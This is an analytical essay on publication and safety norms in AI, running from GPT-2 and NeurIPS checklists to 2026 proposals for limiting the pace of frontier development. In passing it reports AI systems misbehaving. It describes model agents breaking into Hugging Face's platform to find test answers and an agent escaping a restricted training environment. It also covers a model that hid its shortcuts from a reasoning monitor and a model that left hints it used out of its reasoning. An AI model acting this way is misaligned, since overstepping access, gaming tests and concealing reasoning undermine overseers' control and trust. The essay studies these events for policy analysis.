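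The Partnership had been working on publication norms since the GPT-2 dispute. In March 2019 it helped organise a dinner where researchers and managers discussed whether company labs should check for malicious uses before publishing, but they did not agree. It also drafted questions for authors, such as why they might regret a publication a year later. Salesforce's researchers used these questions before releasing their model, but kept their answers confidential.

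The checklist has lasted much longer than the statement. NeurIPS (2026) still requires every author to complete a checklist. It does not require a separate section on broader impacts, but authors should consider possible harms. Under its code of ethics, researchers should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. People who find security flaws should follow the system owners' disclosure procedures. The conference may reject a paper that breaks the code, or withdraw it after publication.

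Other conferences have copied the checklist. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main conferences on language processing, based its own largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version. In 2025 it began publishing authors' answers alongside accepted papers, starting with the EMNLP conference (*EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*). Publication might discourage careless answers, since colleagues can now compare them with the paper.

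### Opinion beyond the loudest critics

Complaints on Twitter are a poor guide to what most machine-learning researchers thought. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) provide a better one in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They emailed a survey to 3,030 people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, a similar conference, and 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of it in September and October 2019. By then the Brown and Salesforce models were online, but OpenAI had not yet released the largest version of GPT-2.

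The survey, conducted in the middle of the GPT-2 dispute, asked whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", meaning a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing a piece of work. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents agreed (20 per cent strongly and 39 per cent somewhat). The survey also asked how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. Eighty-four per cent said researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model.

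The second result casts some doubt on the idea that OpenAI had broken a settled norm. Researchers commonly posted their models, but most did not consider it a duty. OpenAI had published a paper describing its methods and mainly withheld the model, which was the part the fewest researchers thought had to be shared. The published critics may have held a stricter view of openness than most of their colleagues.

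It was also easy to support review in principle, because the question mentioned discussion, not delay or rejection, and nobody had to give up a publication to answer yes. Respondents who knew more about AI safety were more likely to support review, so the true figure will be lower if they were also more likely to answer the survey. The survey took place before NeurIPS announced its rule, so it can't show whether these researchers would have welcomed an impact statement. Still, given the results, it is hard to argue that the field rejected the whole idea of considering harm before publication.

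### An unsettled field, an exaggerated danger or a bad design

People who think the norms came too early can point to the confusion at NeurIPS, where authors didn't know what to write and reviewers didn't know what to flag. More experience would probably have reduced this confusion, although authors got much of that experience by writing the first statements. The field's immaturity is a weaker explanation for the hostility to OpenAI. Many critics appealed to the well-established custom of sharing research, and a more mature field might have held to that custom even more firmly.

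Another explanation is that OpenAI exaggerated the danger. Its own November report gives this some support, since no misuse had been visible in nine months. That doesn't prove the model was harmless, particularly as the largest version was not public for most of that time. But doubts about the danger did not reliably lead to defiance. AI21 thought the risk was overstated and complied anyway. OpenAI's warnings did not persuade Leahy, but someone who largely shared his doubts changed his mind. Other companies still held back models in 2020, which suggests that the apparent false alarm had not ruined the credibility of such warnings. NeurIPS never claimed that any particular paper was dangerous, so exaggeration can't explain the complaints about its statements.

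Poor design explains more of the details. OpenAI told journalists before it told most researchers, and took until May to explain that it planned to release the models in stages. It also gave too few people access, which led directly to two of the copies. The Grover team built its own model after finding OpenAI's terms too restrictive, and the Brown students built theirs after failing to get access. The NeurIPS organisers demanded a statement from everyone without explaining what a good one looked like. Their successors consulted authors, gave more guidance and let them choose where to discuss harms, and the resulting requirement was still in force five years later.

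This comparison isn't perfect, because the checklist also takes less time to complete than a section takes to write. It may have survived as much for that reason as for its better design. Authors had also had a year to get used to the idea. Still, the field was only a year older in 2021, too short a time for its general maturity to explain much of the difference.

A better-designed policy would probably have provoked less anger at OpenAI and perhaps fewer copies of its model. It still would not have lasted, because several groups could afford to train a similar model and the norm depended on all of them holding back.

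### One lab and one gatekeeper

| | GPT-2 staged release, 2019 | NeurIPS statement, 2020 | NeurIPS checklist, from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settledness | Posting models was routine, but few thought it a duty | Papers seldom discussed harms | Authors had one year's experience of discussing them |
| Cost of compliance | Labs gave up credit for releasing a model; researchers lost access | Usually under two hours' work | Answering a list of questions |
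| Proposer | A single company | The conference's organisers | The next year's organisers, after consulting authors |
| Reaction | Loud criticism; six of eight groups held back | About 90% of accepted papers complied; some mockery | Other conferences copied it |
| Outcome | Over within nine months | Dropped after a year | Still compulsory in 2026 |

OpenAI could restrain itself, but it could only try to persuade a small number of other capable groups to give up something valuable. NeurIPS had power over thousands of authors because they wanted to publish there. It asked very little of each author, and nearly all complied, including many who thought the exercise pointless.

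Labs and conferences also acted at different times in a project. A lab can decide what to do with a model before anyone outside has seen it, while a conference sees only finished work, which the authors have often already posted online. Rejecting a paper at that stage punishes the authors but does little to stop the method from spreading. Companies' later safety frameworks, which set out precautions for increasingly capable models, also rely on the lab's control over its own work.

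Both kinds of norm applied to GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers, and its researchers submitted the paper to NeurIPS with a 4,337-word broader impact statement, the longest at the conference, in which they discussed bias and misuse at length. OpenAI had delayed posting the paper because some of its researchers feared that it would speed up AI progress without making AI safer, but NeurIPS gave it a best-paper award. Although the conference could get OpenAI to write about GPT-3's risks, only OpenAI could decide who used the model.

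## Are today's AI safety norms early or late?

OpenAI could limit what people did with GPT-3 because it kept the model on its own servers. Under most of the AI safety norms proposed since 2023, companies would use this control more often, sometimes against their commercial interests. Under one norm, companies would publish safety plans and test models before release. Under another, they would not train a model on its own written reasoning. A third would limit how fast AI advances.

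Only the norm on written reasoning was clearly early by the definition used here. By 2023 companies were already releasing powerful models on their own judgement and racing to train larger ones, so the other two proposals were late, even though the dangers they addressed had hardly appeared. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) in effect describes Collingridge's dilemma for AI.

### Safety frameworks become law

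In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House they would test new models before release, partly with outside experts. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. As the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains, a developer uses a framework to name worrying capabilities in advance and set out how test results will affect its decisions. To test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, the developer might ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their results.

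Most companies complied, at least formally. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve with published frameworks by early 2025. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by the deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March, several weeks before it published a report on the model's safety tests, and 60 British politicians later accused it of breaking its promise.

The companies could also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, Time reported that Anthropic had dropped this promise, and that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, saw little sense in binding Anthropic alone while competitors continued. Both companies kept their tests and reports but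 weakened the parts that might have forced them to stop when a rival did not.

Two California bills then offered an unusually clear comparison. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut down their models. It would also have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, by the same state senator. It requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but does not require audits. Anthropic endorsed it, and opposition was much milder.

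AI companies had more money at stake in 2025 than in 2024, so entrenchment can't explain why they fought the second bill less. That bill required less, and they were already doing much of what it required. This overlap also supports the case for early norms, because the voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024 had made the law easy to obey.

In August 2025, the EU began requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that explains how to comply, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

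### Rules that aimed at the wrong models

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some of the most advanced, had used fewer. Better algorithms had replaced some of the extra computing power that lawmakers expected. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, although this may cover more of its own models than its rivals'.

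The law also did not cover an alarming incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* recounts that the model's agents broke into Hugging Face's platform to look for answers to the test. McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the computing threshold. Testing before release would not have prevented the break-in either, since it happened during a test.

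Existing safety tests are becoming less useful as models improve. As *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out, companies justify releasing a model partly by showing an upper limit on the harm it could do. A model that fails an easy hacking test probably can't manage a hard attack. Once a model passes, the test can no longer rule out the hard attack, and the developer needs a harder test.

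People who favour waiting would expect these problems from rules written in advance. But lawmakers can correct a threshold by changing a number, and the frameworks at least gave companies a procedure to revise.

### Leaving written reasoning alone

Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. Because the steps are in ordinary language, people or other programs can check them for signs that the model will cheat. This works less well if a developer rewards or penalises the steps themselves, since the model may learn to write reasoning that only looks good.

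In March 2025 a team at OpenAI reported evidence of this problem and advised developers against strong training pressure on written reasoning. That July, Korbak, Balesni and about 40 colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They asked developers to measure how informative the reasoning is, publish the results, and consider how their training decisions would affect the reasoning. They did not ask for a ban, and they expected some misbehaviour to escape notice.

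Developers had little to give up, because reasoning models were less than a year old and OpenAI already avoided training o1's reasoning to look acceptable. But the Chinese company DeepSeek had rewarded its R1 model for keeping its reasoning in one language, and had checked both the reasoning and the answers for harmful content.

Hardly anyone opposed the proposal. The main doubt was whether models' written reasoning was reliable enough to be worth protecting. Earlier in 2025, researchers at Anthropic had put hints in test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. People who want to preserve written reasoning can answer that an incomplete record still reveals some misbehaviour.

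The most public test of the norm appeared in October 2026, in Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts less often, but more often took them without saying so. Google cited this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

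Google's explanation is good evidence that this was an accident rather than resistance to the norm, much as American explanations about land mines were evidence that the United States accepted the norm against them. But outsiders know about the accident only because Google reported it. They can't see what other companies reward in training, so a company that quietly broke the norm would look the same as one that followed it.

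The norm could also lose its purpose without anyone breaking it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan acknowledges that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Developers would then have less reason to protect the reasoning that models still write down. Developers have shown little resistance so far, but none has yet had to give up a large performance gain to comply. Scientists similarly accepted the 14-day limit on embryo research before anyone could grow an embryo in the lab for that long.

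### The six-month pause of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

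No leading lab paused, and Musk founded xAI the same year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Timnit Gebru and other researchers who study AI's existing harms objected that the letter focused on imagined dangers and neglected people AI was already hurting, including exploited workers.

The proposed pause would have been hard for OpenAI to accept even if it had shared the concern behind it. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the proposal, and a pause on more powerful models would have let its rivals catch up.

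In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a different reason for rejecting a pause at that time. He says the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the extra months well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is purely an argument for waiting, although it comes from someone whose company would have had to stop.

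In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that labs could agree to cap how much AI's capability grew each year. They meant the cap for systems more powerful than any yet built, so it required nothing of OpenAI at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar".

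### Limits on pace in 2026

Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face suggested what more capable agents might do. He wanted each leading company to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and governments would try to reach agreement with China. He preferred legislation, but because laws take time, he thought companies should also set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

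Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all expressed support for the plan. But President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook".

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who also co-wrote the 2025 position paper on reasoning, proposed common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) lists a successor to the tools that monitor written reasoning as one of his possible milestones. If developers train written reasoning until it is useless for monitoring, they will have less to monitor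 when they reach such a limit.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a lab would have to show its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

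Both companies had by then accepted some delay on their own. OpenAI said that in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment, it had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". On the same day as Altman and Brockman's post, Anthropic said it would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the delay.

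Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference makes sense if Anthropic will accept a long wait only when its rivals have to wait too. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, which suggests investors were not alarmed, but one morning's price is weak evidence of what the delay will cost.

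### Kaplan's objection to perplexity

To compute a model's pretraining loss, researchers give it text it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it assigns to each word or part of a word that actually comes next. For *N* such pieces of text,

loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p*.

A perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the two rank models in the same order.

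Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal, publishes Anthropic's own loss figures and offers to collaborate on shared measures. His main criticism is that loss reflects only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and this can make it far more capable without changing the loss. The figures that IT之家 reports from his article illustrate the problem:

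| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to pursue high scores. He would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, outside audits, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

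Kaplan accepts that labs should limit their pace but disputes how to measure it. This is the milder kind of dispute over a norm, yet it could still block the proposal, because labs that agree in principle can argue about measures for a long time without any of them having to stop.

If AI labs set a safety limit today, they may not have long before a model reaches it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen at about 0.156 a year. Suppose labs set a limit 0.05 below today's lowest loss. The first model would have reached it in about 2.3 years at the old rate, but would reach it in less than four months at the new one.

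### Objections from outside the labs

Many critics of the 2026 proposals did not object to slowing down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The American Conservative predicts a cartel, because strict rules would burden new companies more than rich, established ones. It also questions the evaluators' independence, noting that METR has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic.

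Others think the proposals are too weak. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate", and doubts that the company should race to build superintelligence to set an example.

The Associated Press reports that a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

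The lawsuit shows why norms are awkward in a commercial field. A lab wants its rivals to make the same sacrifice, but when rivals agree to hold back a product, their customers may suspect them of fixing the market. The biologists who signed Berg's letter in 1974 were mostly competing for discoveries rather than customers. A suit like this would have been less likely in March 2023, when few people paid for chatbots, so the delay seems to have created at least one new opponent.

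### What changed between 2023 and 2026

| | Safety frameworks, 2023–24 | Written reasoning, 2025 | Six-month pause, 2023 | Limits on pace, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settledness | Companies released models on their own judgement | Reasoning models new; practice varied | Labs already raced to train larger models | The same race, with AI doing more of the work |
| Cost of compliance | Tests and reports; perhaps a halted project | Little so far | Six months, and possibly OpenAI's lead | Weeks so far; unknown until labs set a limit |
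| Proposer | Companies and governments | Researchers, many of them at leading labs | A non-profit and mostly outside signatories | Heads of leading labs |
| Reaction | Wide adoption; lobbying against stricter law | Little objection; one reported accident | No leading lab paused | Rivals' support; a lawsuit; government refusals |
| Outcome by December 2026 | Partly law; strictest promises weakened | Apparently still followed | Never took effect | Separate delays; no shared limit |

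The heads of AI companies were friendlier to limits in 2026 than in 2023, even though investment had grown. Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, and it still delayed its next model. So resistance doesn't simply grow with investment, and companies with a large financial stake can still support some limits.

The two requests were very different, though. The 2023 letter asked for an immediate pause, of a stated length, on AI development above a stated level, and most of its signatories did not run the labs that would have had to stop. Altman and Brockman named no level and asked for something they could help design. Even Amodei does not support the earlier request. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

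Altman and Brockman's positions can be compared more closely because they have supported a limit on pace twice. In May 2023, a limit would have required no sacrifice from them. By November 2026, they had published figures that help competitors and had paused some training, and they still supported a limit. But they have not had to stop at an agreed limit while a rival kept going, which would be a harder test of their support.

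Comparing the two requests also can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of alarm, because the attack on Hugging Face happened between them. Amodei cites that attack as one of his two main reasons for changing his mind about pace.

### The 2023 warning of a backlash

A few months after the pause letter, a post on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, warned that people worried about AI might have been too successful too soon. Politicians and scientists were staking their reputations on the danger being real. If AI capable of causing extinction was still more than ten years away, the public would spend those years enjoying AI's benefits and seeing only its lesser harms. By 2028 the alarm would look silly, just as the real danger approached, and people would be harder to persuade again.

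The post recommended admitting that nobody knew when such AI would arrive, working with researchers on AI's present harms, and not assuming that everyone now agreed. It did not recommend staying silent. One reader replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would think in 2033 that the warnings had been false. Another expected many people to think so, because people who benefit from a technology tend to think it is harmless.

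A backlash came before 2028. After Newsom's veto in 2024, Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Leicht wrote later that year, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, that safety advocates faced political adversity and had few recent policy wins. However, the opponents talked mostly about innovation and competition with China, and didn't need a failed prediction to object.

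Support then recovered in 2026, when progress sped up and agents began causing trouble outside the lab. The post was right that the 2023 agreement was shallow, but so far it has been wrong about what would weaken that agreement and for how long. Its central scenario depended on progress being slow, and it wasn't, so these years provide little evidence about whether a long quiet period would have discredited the alarm. They do suggest that a community can raise an alarm early, lose the argument, and be heard again once it has concrete examples to cite.

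Leicht worries that supporters get stuck on a particular demand. He says a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations, would have been unworkable by 2025. The first example holds up well, but the second was more viable than it seemed, since Anthropic began recommending the same threshold the following June.

### Money, rivals and speed

The limits in biology mostly applied to small fields that depended on public grants. A funder could refuse to pay for mirror life, and a few laboratories could agree not to work on it. Frontier AI depends on private money. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars of computing. Universities can't afford that, so they and public funders have little to withhold.

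Companies have gained power over publication that funders lack. Transformer reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind tightened control over what their staff could publish from about 2022. A former OpenAI employee recalled policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering. An employer with this control could enforce a safety norm very effectively, but it could also suppress research showing that the norm was needed.

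AI also has more competitors than mirror biology, and some are beyond the reach of American law. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If Chinese labs kept their present pace, a six-week American delay would cut the current lead by at most about a quarter. ChinaTalk expects a smaller loss, since Chinese labs would have fewer new American advances to learn from. On these figures, the fear that rivals won't comply is a better argument against a long pause than against a short one.

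Speed may be the most important difference. Embryologists had about 30 years between agreeing to the 14-day limit and reaching it. A review of Anthropic's internal data found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even an AI rule that is proposed early can be too late by the time a committee agrees on its wording.

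### Three readings of the AI record

Someone who favours early norms would first cite written reasoning. Researchers proposed that norm before companies had built much on the alternative, and it has met the least resistance of the three. The next example would be safety frameworks, which companies adopted when they were still mostly paperwork and which made a later law easier to pass. Labs did not agree on a limit to the pace of development in 2023. They now have to negotiate one while shareholders, subscribers and two governments watch, perhaps only months before they would reach it.

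People who favor waiting can reply that the early rules were often wrong. A computing threshold missed most of one leading company's models within a year of becoming law, and pre-release tests missed an attack by an unreleased model. A pause in 2023 would have given researchers six months to study systems too weak for them to learn much from. The heads of the leading labs came to support a slowdown only when they had their own evidence, and they can now say what they would do with the time.

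How hard a norm is to follow, who proposed it and how it is enforced explain more of the details than timing does. Companies kept the parts of their frameworks that were easy to follow and weakened the promises that might have made them stop while their competitors continued. California's governor rejected a demanding bill and signed a lighter one a year later. Leaving models' reasoning untrained has been easy, and the people who proposed it included some who would have to do it. The delays of 2026 are harder to explain this way because they were hard on the companies and no gatekeeper required them, unless the companies expected the delays to lead to a law that would bind everyone else.

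The proposed cut from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations could help decide between these accounts. As with the NIH's draft biosafety policy, someone could compare objections from developers that would take on new duties with objections from those that already have them.

Limits on pace need a different test. Every three months, each lab could privately tell an outside evaluator the strictest limit it would accept if all its rivals were bound, and the strictest it would accept if none were. The evaluator would also record how close the lab was to the limit it had named. If labs name looser limits as they get closer, that would support acting early. If their answers depend mainly on whether rivals are bound, enforcement matters more than acting early. If they name stricter limits after new evidence of danger, waiting for that evidence also matters more.

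Anthropic will face a smaller version of this test in January 2027, when it has to decide whether to start training. It has said it will extend the delay if its safety work isn't ready. By then its competitors may have released better models, and that promise will be harder to keep than it was in November.
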